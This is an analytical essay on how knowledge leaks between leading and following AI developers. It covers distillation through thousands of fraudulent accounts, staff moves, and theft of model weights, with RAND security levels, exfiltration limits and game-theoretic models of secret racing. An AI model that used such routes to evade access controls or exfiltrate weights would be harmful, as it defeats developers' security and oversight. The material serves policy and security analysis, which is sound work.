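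SemiAnalysis argues that the gap moves in cycles, in which a leading developer jumps ahead by finding something new, such as training models to reason at length, and others then work out what it did and catch up. An estimate made just before a jump will therefore look very different from one made just after. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, its answer to OpenAI's first reasoning model.

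In the same comparison, open models are four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Epoch's researchers suspect that developers of open models work harder at raising their scores on public tests. If so, public benchmarks make the gap look smaller than it is.

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July, about five weeks after the launch of Fable 5. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week later, covers 41 tasks that involved attacking browser software. K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on 20 tasks on average.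 A follower can therefore match the leader on many tests and still be far behind on the ones that matter most to a particular user.

### Papers and open weights

Published research is the most visible channel. Leading American developers published both the transformer and the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. But leaders seldom publish the weights of their best models. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, that scores 141 on Epoch AI's index. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scores 150, but kept the weights private. The month before, Alibaba had released an open model that scores 146, so followers already had a better model than gpt-oss-120b.

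Open weights spread knowledge mostly among the followers. In April 2026 the newest models from Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba were within two index points of one another. Sharing could explain this, since each developer can study the others' models and methods. But the three also face similar limits on chips and can learn from the same American products, which would keep them close even without sharing.

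The leader also learns from its followers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that developers with the most computing power can copy those with less, especially when those with less publish their models. For example, DeepSeek published GRPO, a way to train models by trial and error that needs less computing power, and American developers can use it too. In the simple gap law, this learning increases d, the leader's speed advantage. Openness in China helps Chinese developers keep up with one another, but it narrows the gap with the United States only if it helps them more than it helps American developers.

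### Departing staff and stolen files

Researchers who change employers take tacit know-how with them. Some leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI in France, while many others leave universities for the richest companies.

Higher pay helps the leading American developers attract and keep researchers. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Their pay is still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff moves are therefore likely to spread secrets faster among American developers than from the United States to China. But these figures don't measure how much a departing researcher's knowledge improves the new employer's models.

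Some staff take files as well. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice, Ding copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in 2022 and 2023, while secretly working with technology companies in China.

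The verdict came almost three years after Ding stopped copying, so even a successful prosecution provides evidence only about leaks from several generations of models ago. It also establishes what Ding took, but not whether any developer used it to build a better model. Stolen designs for chips and data centres take time to use because someone still has to manufacture the chips, whereas stolen weights would give the recipient a finished model immediately.

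### Learning from a leader's answers

A follower can also distil the leader's models, which means training its own models on their answers. Distillation is common and often legitimate, since developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. Most of the dispute is about rivals that distil a developer's models without permission.

In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It said this broke its terms of service and its ban on use from China. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* gives the breakdown:

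- MiniMax had 13 million exchanges, and switched to new versions of Claude within 24 hours.
- Moonshot had 3.4 million, mainly about using software tools and interpreting images.
- DeepSeek had over 150,000, mainly about reasoning and ways around censorship.

None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations. OpenAI made a similar accusation that month, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers, according to Just Security. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*.

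These numbers come from the accusers, who can count exchanges but cannot see how the accused developers used them. Fortune (2026) also asked where ordinary industry practice begins, since a rival that tests Claude or uses it to write code sends it large numbers of questions too.

The three allegations involve such different volumes of data that they are hardly comparable. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax might have collected 100 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), and says that about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model. MiniMax's estimated total works out at about 7,700 tokens per exchange. At that length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain about 1.2 billion tokens. A carefully chosen set of that size could still be useful, but it is unlikely to explain much of DeepSeek's general progress.

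Epoch's analysis, which does not rely on Anthropic's account, weakly suggests that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but the evidence is uneven. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into some of Alibaba's Qwen models, the saving in computing power was more than a hundredfold on one mathematics test but only several-fold on a test of graduate-level science. The open model Olmo 3 was trained on a sixth as much text as comparable models, but distillation was only part of its training method, so the saving from distillation alone was probably smaller.

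A small model can learn only so much through distillation. R1 solved 80% of the problems on a mathematics competition. After distillation, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) solved 73%, and one with 1.5 billion solved 29%. Followers probably still need to train their models by trial and error for them to reason well across many kinds of task. Epoch therefore doubts that distillation makes up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. A fourfold saving, for example, would still leave a 2.5-fold disadvantage.

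The Chinese developer Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. If that is right, Z.ai had been relying significantly on American models. It still released GLM-5.4 in November, which it built on an existing model with a quarter as many parameters as the planned flagship. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three to four times its size.

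The abilities that followers lack might also show how much they distil. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as an explanation for Kimi K3's poor hacking results. This would make sense if American models often refuse to help with hacking, because a follower would then have fewer good answers to learn from. But GLM-5.2 does not fit the pattern, since CAISI estimated that it was closer to the leaders on hacking than overall.

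### Knowing that it can be done

Sometimes a follower gains a lot just from learning that something works. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several rivals built their own within months, some with several times less computing power. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI compares this to running a four-minute mile, which other runners did soon after the first one managed it.

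A dispute in mathematics shows how hard it can be to tell whether such a leak happened. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

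The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because someone can hear about work without seeing it. If OpenAI heard that a particular method was promising, the leak may have been a sentence or two. Otherwise, two groups with powerful AI reached similar ideas at about the same time, and nothing leaked. The finished proof cannot show which happened.

When AI can work out the details in days, a short hint can be almost as useful as a full description. The hint would be much less useful to a follower whose AI was too weak to finish the proof. Hints also help more in mathematics than in training large models, where the follower still needs enough chips and perhaps three months for the training run.

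### Why a steady lag does not reveal the leakage rate

Suppose the leader advances at a steady speed ν and the follower keeps pace, always L years behind. The capability gap is then

G = νL

Leakage gives the follower δG a year, and its total progress is ν a year. If s is the share of its progress that comes from leakage, then s = δG/ν = δL, so

δ = s/L

The lag gives L but says nothing about s. The table shows the leakage rates that would fit two of the measured lags:

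| Share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader | δ with a lag of 4 months | δ with a lag of 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.75 a year | 0.38 a year |
| 50% | 1.5 a year | 0.75 a year |
| 80% | 2.4 a year | 1.2 a year |

Gan's figure of 81% belongs near the bottom row, but it depends on a judgement about catch-up time. At the rate of 0.23 a year from Mansfield's sample, a follower eight months behind would get only about 15% of its progress from the leader. The steady lag is compatible with both percentages.

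It is hard to believe that nothing leaks, because the follower would then have to match the leader's speed by itself. Epoch AI calculates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Yet these two companies use much more of their computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not replaced their own research. Some of those experiments may be attempts to get borrowed ideas working. If so, even the companies' own accounts would not cleanly separate research from copying.

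Skill matters too. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) argues that the simplest explanation for Z.ai's success is that it is very good at its work. Z.ai's researchers released their first GLM model in March 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT. A company with that much experience would probably progress quickly on its own and also be better at copying, so its success is evidence for both independent progress and copying.

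Access to chips can also affect the gap between leader and follower. If their computing power grows at the same rate, the gap may stay the same even if leakage changes little. Epoch tentatively gives this as the reason Chinese developers have not fallen further behind.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 will make the causes harder to separate. It requires licences for large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Chinese developers had been renting this computing power because they could not import the chips. Unnamed people told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

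That change alone would increase Moonshot's measured lag by three months on average, even if each new model were as close to the leader on release day as before. Between releases, Moonshot's best model stays the same while the leader keeps improving. This adds an average of three months to the lag when releases are six months apart, and six months when they are twelve months apart.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American developers are also restricting access to their models. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, supporters of chip controls and supporters of stricter rules on distillation could both claim success. They may both be partly right, since losing chips slows a follower's own research and also reduces its capacity to copy, because it needs chips to train on the answers it has collected.

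Better data could separate the causes. The most useful would come from restrictions that reach different developers at different times. For example, if Anthropic blocked MiniMax's accounts six months before Moonshot's, and both companies kept their chips, the difference in their progress over those six months would roughly measure how much distillation from Claude had helped. A follower could also train two small models, one with answers from rivals' models in its data and one without, and compare them. Records of when its staff first heard of each technique, and when they got it working, would help measure the other channels. Outsiders would also need to know how much computing power the follower had and how good the leader's unreleased models were at each date.

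A pause by the leader would be even more informative, because a follower that depended on leaks would slow down as it caught up, unlike one that relied on its own research.

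## How do secrecy and sharing change the race?

The analysis so far assumes that the leakage rate is fixed and that developers don't react to it. But a developer that expects rivals to copy its work may do less research, and it can also choose how much to publish, sell or hide.

Copying affects the incentive to do research in two opposite ways. An innovation is worth less if a rival will soon have it too. But a firm's effort depends on how much the next innovation would add to its profits, and copying can increase that gain. A firm with a long lead earns good profits whether or not it innovates again. Once a rival catches up, competition reduces those profits, and the firm needs another innovation to restore them.

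### How much copying makes research fastest?

*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) combines both effects in one model. Each industry has two firms, and each innovation lowers a firm's costs by a fixed factor. A firm that is level or ahead can pay for research that may take it one step further. A follower must draw level before it can take the lead, which is why the economists call this step-by-step innovation. The follower can catch up through its own research, and imitation gives it an extra chance, h, of catching up at no cost. Either way, it closes the whole gap at once. If h is 0.2 a year, imitation closes 20% of the gap a year on average, so h has the same average effect as a δ of 0.2, but the gap closes in jumps.

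In the version fitted roughly to the post-war American economy, each innovation cuts costs by about 12%. If the two firms' products are interchangeable, level firms make no profit. The first step ahead is then worth 12% of the industry's revenue, while the tenth adds only about 4%, so level firms do more research than leaders. Both level firms also push the frontier forward, whereas in an industry with a leader, only the leader does.

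More copying discourages every firm, but it also makes firms level more often. The trade-off is easiest to see when innovations are so large that one step gives the leader nearly all the profit there is. The leader then stops doing research until the follower catches up. If a level firm innovates at the rate x₀ and a follower catches up through its own research at the rate x₁, the frontier advances at the rate

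2x₀ × (x₁ + h)/(2x₀ + x₁ + h)

The fraction is the share of time that the firms are level. For illustration, suppose that level firms each earn a third of the industry's revenue before research costs, that a leader earns all of it, and that the interest rate is 3%. Innovating at the rate x costs 10x² times the industry's yearly revenue. The model then gives:

| Ease of imitation, h (per year) | Innovation rate of each level firm (per year) | Share of time the firms are level | Frontier innovations per decade |
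|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 22% | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 37% | 1.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 53% | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 82% | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 94% | 0.60 |

Aghion and colleagues find the same rise and fall for smaller innovations. A little imitation usually speeds up growth, and a great deal always brings it close to zero. But when competition is nearly perfect and innovations are not too large, any imitation slows growth. AI could become one of these exceptions if customers come to see the leading models as interchangeable.

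The amount of copying that is best for growth is also the amount that makes the race fastest. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly might prefer either much less copying or much more. The model assumes that leaders ease off when they have little more to gain from the market. An AI developer that hopes to dominate the world, or whose better AI makes its next advance cheaper, has less reason to ease off. In the model, research costs a leader the same however far ahead it is, so the model has no feedback rate r.

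### Should a larger lead get more protection?

Acemoglu and Akcigit (2012), in *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation*, find that it is better to give more protection to firms with large leads than to those with small ones, even though firms far ahead do the least research. They extend the step-by-step model so that the rate at which a leader's patent expires, η, can depend on the size of its lead. When the patent expires, the follower copies the leader's technology and draws level.

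They explain the reason with a simplified version in which no lead can exceed two steps. As long as every firm does some research, the innovation rate of a firm one step ahead is

constant + η₁ − 2η₂

where η₁ and η₂ are the expiry rates for leads of one and two steps. If the government raises both rates from 0 to 0.1, this firm's innovation rate falls by 0.1. If it raises only η₁, the firm's innovation rate goes up by 0.1. The firm's present position has become less secure while the next one is still safe, so it has more to gain from moving on. Acemoglu and Akcigit call this a trickle-down effect, because protection for large leads also motivates firms with small leads, which hope to reach that safety.

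Under the best policy in the full model, a leader one step ahead has roughly an even chance of losing its patent within a year (η₁ = 0.71). A leader two steps ahead has about an 8% chance, and a leader three or more steps ahead keeps its patent permanently. Compared with permanent patents for everyone, this policy raises growth from 1.86% to 2.04% a year with fewer researchers. If every leader must have the same protection, permanent patents are best.

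The result is weaker when followers have to catch up one step at a time. Protection that increases with the lead is still best for consumers, but growth is about 2.5% a year, the same as when all patents last 50 years on average. Consumers gain because closer competition lowers prices.

In the gap law, this policy would make δ high for small gaps and close to zero for large ones. AI developers could develop a similar pattern without any policy, since a developer with a larger lead has more to protect and may spend more on security. But a leader three steps ahead would then lose its lead only if the follower caught up through its own research. Acemoglu and Akcigit judge policies by consumers' welfare, and their model doesn't include disasters or a leader that takes over the world. If those are the main worries, it may be worth giving up some growth to have knowledge leak faster when leads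 are large than when they are small.

### What does hoarding cost?

A leader can also limit copying by keeping its innovations to itself. If it sells nothing, it earns no revenue from its technology. It also loses outside contributions, such as customer data, fault reports and improvements by other researchers, which Hanson thought essential to progress. Investors may eventually refuse to fund a company with no sales. Kokotajlo's toy model of hoarded ideas includes none of these drawbacks. If they are large enough, every leader has to share in the end, and secrecy can't push δ below some minimum.

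A leader can avoid much of the cost by using its best model internally and selling a weaker one. The profit formula in Aghion and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how much revenue this would sacrifice. When products are interchangeable and each innovation cuts costs by 12%, a leader that sells a product only half as many steps ahead as its best one would keep the following share of its profits:

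| Actual lead | Lead of the product it sells | Share of profits kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 1 step | 53% |
| 4 steps | 2 steps | 56% |
| 10 steps | 5 steps | 65% |
| 20 steps | 10 steps | 78% |

As a leader's lead grows, it loses relatively less by hiding half of it, because customers compare only the models on sale. If its second-best model still beats every rival's best, it can withhold its best model and keep most of its customers, along with the data and investment they bring. A leader in a close race has no such model. The risk of losing customers therefore puts the most pressure to share on leaders with small leads, and does little to make a leader that is far ahead share.

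Aghion and colleagues also let leaders in their economic model shelve an innovation so that followers could not learn from the finished product. Leaders did so in some cases, but never when the innovation put them only one step ahead. A shelved innovation in their model has no use until the firm puts it into production. Withholding is more attractive to an AI developer, which can use an unreleased AI model for research immediately.

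Selling a weaker model could turn a stable gap into a growing one. With the opening section's values of d = 1, r = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, the gap settles at 5. Suppose instead that followers learn only from what the leader sells, and that the leader never sells anything more than 2 units ahead of them. Leakage can then supply at most 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit a year, which only cancels out d, so the feedback makes the gap grow without limit. If the leader and followers start level, the gap reaches 10 after about eight years, compared with about 4 if the leader had sold its best model throughout. The calculation ignores lost revenue, which would lower d, and assumes that no knowledge of the internal model leaks through staff, spies or theft. Those leaks matter more as the company keeps a larger share of its lead internal.

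Licensing the technology to a direct rival is even less attractive to a leader than selling it to customers. Acemoglu and Akcigit calculate that a leader would lose more by letting its follower catch up than the follower would gain, so no fee would satisfy both. This is because two evenly matched firms compete away profits that the leader could have kept. A leader would therefore share willingly with a rival only if it got something other than money in return.

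### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

The rival's restraint could be worth more than a fee. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, model two states racing towards transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. Neither state knows how many discoveries it needs to get there. In each period, a state that pays for research may make a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. The first state to reach transformative AI gains from then on, while the other suffers a lasting loss.

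Under the deal, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap stays the same until the leader wins. The follower gives up its chance of winning but gets a steady supply of tested technology without doing the research, and both states avoid the accidents that the follower's research would have caused. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

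Whether the deal holds depends on the gap and on how valuable ordinary AI discoveries are along the way:

- **Low value:** A large enough gap prevents a race. The follower either accepts the deal or gives up without one.
- **Middling value:** The gap may have to be neither too small nor too large. This happens when discoveries are frequent, each has only a small chance of being the final breakthrough, and winning matters a great deal.
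- **High value:** No gap makes the deal work, because at least one state always prefers to race.

In the paper's worked example of the middle case, the deal holds only when the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it has too good a chance of winning to stop. If it is three or more behind, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries. A higher cost of losing can make cooperation easier. In the example, losing costs four times as much as a period's research. If it cost only as much as a period's research, the follower would accept the deal even when close behind, but the leader would not fear a race enough to share at any gap.

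Paying the follower in cash often works less well than sharing knowledge. While the follower does no research, the gap keeps growing, and eventually the leader could stop paying without risking a serious race. The follower expects this and would start racing before that point. The leader expects that too, so the deal may fail before it begins. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because the follower stays close enough to be a threat. For some other parameter values, though, cash works and sharing doesn't.

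Stafford and Trager's historical example is the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed only on a ban. Countries without the bomb objected, and the final text promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. It is uncertain whether the promise did much to keep that number low. Stafford and Trager cite research which found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek the bomb, but also evidence that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

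Unwanted leaks could undermine such a deal in AI. In the model, the follower receives only what the leader chooses to share. If spying and distillation already give the follower most of the leader's older discoveries, the leader has little left to offer, and its threat to stop sharing is weaker. Leaks could also shrink the gap until the follower prefers to race. But if the gap is too large for the leader to want a deal, moderate leakage could bring the follower close enough to get one.

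For some parameter values, the deal survives even if the leader can't observe the follower's research, or if the follower can't observe the leader's discoveries. When the follower can't observe them, the leader shares one discovery at fixed intervals. Stafford and Trager also argue that a leader can often hide its progress only by not selling products based on it. This is a weaker deterrent to secrecy if hidden models are useful inside the company.

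### What a head start in secret is worth

When rivals try to slow down together, secrecy can increase the temptation to cheat. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety improves at a fixed speed g below 1. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can avoid this risk by pacing, which means advancing only as fast as safety does.

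Suppose each firm keeps a new model internal for a time L before deploying it, and its rival learns of the model only then. A firm that breaks away at full speed gains 1 − g on its rival per unit of time, and the rival doesn't notice until L has passed. By then the firm's lead has grown to

(1 − g) × L

The rival can respond by racing too, but both firms have the same top speed, so it never catches up. For example, if safety improves at half of top speed and the rival takes a year to respond, the cheater gains a permanent lead worth six months of progress at top speed. If the rival responded at once, the cheater would gain no lead.

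Whether pacing can last depends on the risk of disaster as well as the delay. Suppose that a firm's profits rise by about 20% for each year of full-speed progress it makes and fall by about 10% for each year its rival makes. The firms discount future profits at 30% a year, and safety improves at half of full speed. If the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives these limits:

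| Yearly risk of disaster while AI is ahead of safety | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Pacing fails at any delay |
| 6% | 11 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6 years |
| 10% or more | Pacing can last at any delay |

At low risk, each firm would rather race even if its rival could see everything immediately. At high risk, a firm prefers to keep pacing even if its rival might be racing. The delay before a rival sees what a firm is doing matters only at intermediate risk, where the fear of setting off a race holds each firm back. Even there, racing is also an equilibrium, so a short delay makes restraint possible but does not ensure it.

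This model assumes that a secret AI doesn't benefit its owner until the firm deploys it. If the firm could use the AI to speed up its research, its progress would also speed up as its lead grew, as in the gap law. Its lead when the rival noticed would then be (1 − g)(e^(rL) − 1)/r. With r at 1 a year and the other values as before, a one-year delay would give a lead of about ten months of full-speed progress instead of six. The table would therefore overstate how long the delay can be before pacing fails.

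The model assumes that no knowledge leaks, so the cheater's lead is permanent. If the rival could copy deployed models, the lead would shrink after their release, and the firm would gain less by cheating. A spy who learned only that the firm had a much better model, and nothing about how it worked, would also discourage cheating, because the rival could respond sooner. Fudenberg and Koh suggest achieving the same result openly by letting outside evaluators track a firm's internal models. This reveals how far ahead the firm is without revealing how to catch up.

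More transparency does not always make a race safer, though. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that revealing rivals' capabilities lowers the risk if they turn out to be far apart but raises it if they turn out to be close. How quickly firms learn that a rival has stopped also matters. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms that stop developing AI can never restart, and each would prefer the other to stop first. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both may carry on until disaster strikes. But faster news also gives each firm more reason to wait for the other to stop. So when the firms only partly trust each other to act rationally, a modest improvement in transparency can rule out an early stop that was possible before, and only a larger improvement makes it possible again.

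## What does a rival gain by stealing or renting a leader's model?

A leader that publishes nothing and sells only its second-best model can still have its best one stolen. Most leaks reveal one piece of what the leader knows, such as a training technique, which the follower then has to get working. But stolen weights are the finished result of years of work, and a follower with enough chips can use them almost immediately.

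Model weights are an attractive target because they combine the leader's spending on computing power, its training data and its improvements in algorithms, according to a RAND (2024) report on protecting them. Training alone reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival needs all three ingredients to reproduce such weights, but a thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and a description of its architecture, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights.

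### What a copy leaves out

A rival that steals a model's weights has a model as good as the leader's was on the day of the theft. The weights do not include the training code, the data or the records of failed experiments, so the rival still has to learn how to build the next model. It can train the stolen model further and use it to help with research, which may make up for some of what is missing.

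Methods also leak by different routes than weights do. RAND points out that an architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and that many people inside a company need to know it. Weights take up terabytes, and hardly anyone needs to read the whole file. Limiting transfers out of a data centre to one megabyte a second would make copying two terabytes take 23 days, but it would not stop someone from sending out a one-page description of a training method.

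A stolen copy also starts to become outdated immediately. A thief who can't improve it will be a year behind the leader again after a year.

The largest omission may be computing power. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a leading model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, running one copy at 50 tokens a second for a year would cost about $8,000, and running 10,000 copies would cost $79 million, as much as training GPT-4. A government could afford that, but it might not be able to buy the chips.

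In AI 2027, an intelligence-explosion scenario, China steals both American weights and American algorithmic secrets but never fully closes the gap. The AI Futures Project attributes this to China's having less computing power. It assumes that China puts 10% of the world's advanced AI chips into one national project, while the leading American project has 15–20%, so immediately after a theft China could run between half and two-thirds as many copies of the same model. In the gap law, theft brings G close to zero but leaves much of d, the leader's constant speed advantage, in place. The forecast covers the years to 2028, and the group thinks China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion came in the 2030s, because China might by then make enough chips of its own.

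### A lead that resets at random

The following calculation is an original illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows at rate g, and each theft resets it to a small base value. Thefts happen independently at random times, averaging θ a year.

In the long run, the chance that more than t years have passed since the last theft is e^(−θt). The ratio needs ln(k)/g years to grow to k times its base, so the chance of finding it above that level is

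k^(−θ/g)

The average ratio is θ/(θ − g) times the base if θ is larger than g, and infinite otherwise. With g = 1, so that the ratio grows about 2.7-fold a year without theft, this gives:

| Thefts per year (θ) | Median ratio, in multiples of the base | Chance of more than 10 times the base | Chance of more than 100 times the base | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1% | 0.01% | 2 |
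| 1 | 2 | 10% | 1% | infinite |
| 0.5 | 4 | 32% | 10% | infinite |
| 0.25 | 16 | 56% | 32% | infinite |

The average is infinite, even though the median is 4, because of rare, very long periods without a theft. With one theft every two years on average, the expected ratio ten years after the start is about 296 times the base. Half of that figure comes from the 0.7% chance that no theft has happened. The expected ratio keeps rising as the race continues.

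Much of the risk comes from the irregular timing of thefts. If thefts came exactly two years apart, the ratio would never exceed 7.4 times the base. Random thefts at the same average rate leave it above ten times the base about a third of the time. The longest interval between thefts therefore matters more than the average to anyone who fears that the leader will use a brief period of overwhelming superiority.

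The same comparison works with feedback. Suppose nothing leaks between thefts, so the gap grows at the rate d + rG, and each theft returns it to zero. If θ is larger than r, the average gap is d/(θ − r), which is also the resting gap under a steady leak with δ = θ. With the opening section's values of d = 1 and r = 0.3, and one theft every two years on average, the average gap is 5. A steady leak would hold the gap at 5, but with random thefts it is below 1.7 half the time and above 10 about a tenth of the time.

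The illustration leaves out a great deal:

- **Chips and skill.** A thief with less computing power than the leader would start from a higher base after each theft, and one that could barely run the model would gain little.
- **Reactions.** A leader that discovers a theft will tighten its security, while a thief that escapes notice may be able to steal again soon. Thefts would then come in clusters with longer intervals between them, which makes very large leads more common than the formula implies.
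- **Changing speeds.** If research became four times faster and thefts did not, two thefts a year would leave a 32% chance of a tenfold excess instead of 1%. In the other direction, a thief that used the stolen model for its own research would slow the growth of the next gap.
- **The model itself.** The calculation treats the stolen AI as a tool, though it might have goals of its own.

### How well do developers protect their weights?

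RAND consulted 32 experts on information security and AI about how to keep model weights safe. Its report describes 38 ways to attack the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND also defines five security levels, from SL1 to SL5. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, SL1 holds off only amateurs, SL3 deals with organised criminals and some insiders, and SL5 is for a developer that is a priority target of a state.

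In *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The estimate is undated, and the speaker noted that developers do not publish their levels. The speaker also said that the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn the highest level into a standard that companies could adopt.

A security level does not translate directly into a value for θ. As an illustration, suppose that a state making a determined effort against an SL5 developer has a 10–20% chance of success within two years. That makes θ about 0.05–0.11 a year. With g = 1, the leader's advantage would exceed ten times the base ratio roughly 77–89% of the time, so theft would do little to limit its lead.

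Current security falls well short of that. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic described protections meant to stop most attackers outside governments, including criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excluded from this goal state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with comparable resources, and employees who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Until May 2025, the only insiders it excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state.

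*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's next report, relays a broader admission that no leading AI developer can currently stop the most capable state attackers. The defences therefore do not cover the attackers that matter most in a race between countries. Anthropic also says in the 19 October 2026 version of its safety roadmap that it cannot promise any particular level of protection against future attackers.

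Much stronger security would slow the leader down. According to Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race*, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky said that protecting weights from states would take "extreme" measures, which seemed incompatible in the near term with developing AI at high speed. In the illustration, a leader that halved θ but became a fifth slower would still raise its average gap, measured in logarithms, by 60%. But it would also be slower in competing with domestic rivals that were not stealing from it, and it may worry about those rivals most.

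Anthropic has started to measure how much extreme security reduces productivity. In May it doubted that isolated networks, which have no connection to the outside world, would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The prototype mainly tested the effect on productivity and did not include physical security to match.

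### Has anyone stolen a leading model?

RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Both models appeared online, so they became available to every follower. No state or rival developer is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model.

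In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an access key that made Claude Mythos Preview reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors took no weights, so the incident was more like renting a model without permission than stealing one.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that θ is low. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company may not notice the theft, and one that does may not announce it. If only a fifth of thefts ever became public, the chance of hearing about none in three years would be 74% with an average of one theft every two years, and still 30% with an average of two a year.

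### Does better AI help thieves or defenders?

In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest gains in hacking ability since Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began testing, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. But UK AISI tests whole attacks on simulated networks that have no active defenders. A real developer has people and software watching for intruders, so success in these tests does not show that a model could steal weights.

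Results on real software and hardware are more mixed. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model succeeded on 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". In real attacks, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026*, AI has removed much of the advantage in labour and tools that state-sponsored operations had over individual attackers. If so, better AI may increase θ mainly by adding new thieves, such as smaller countries, criminals who sell to the highest bidder and unscrupulous companies. The strongest states could already carry out many of these attacks without AI.

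Defenders have an advantage in timing because a leader can use its best model to search its own systems for weaknesses before any rival has a comparable model. The Decoder reports that the AI Security Institute sees the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. In 2026, Anthropic used such a period to give selected organisations early access to a powerful hacking model so that they could secure important software.

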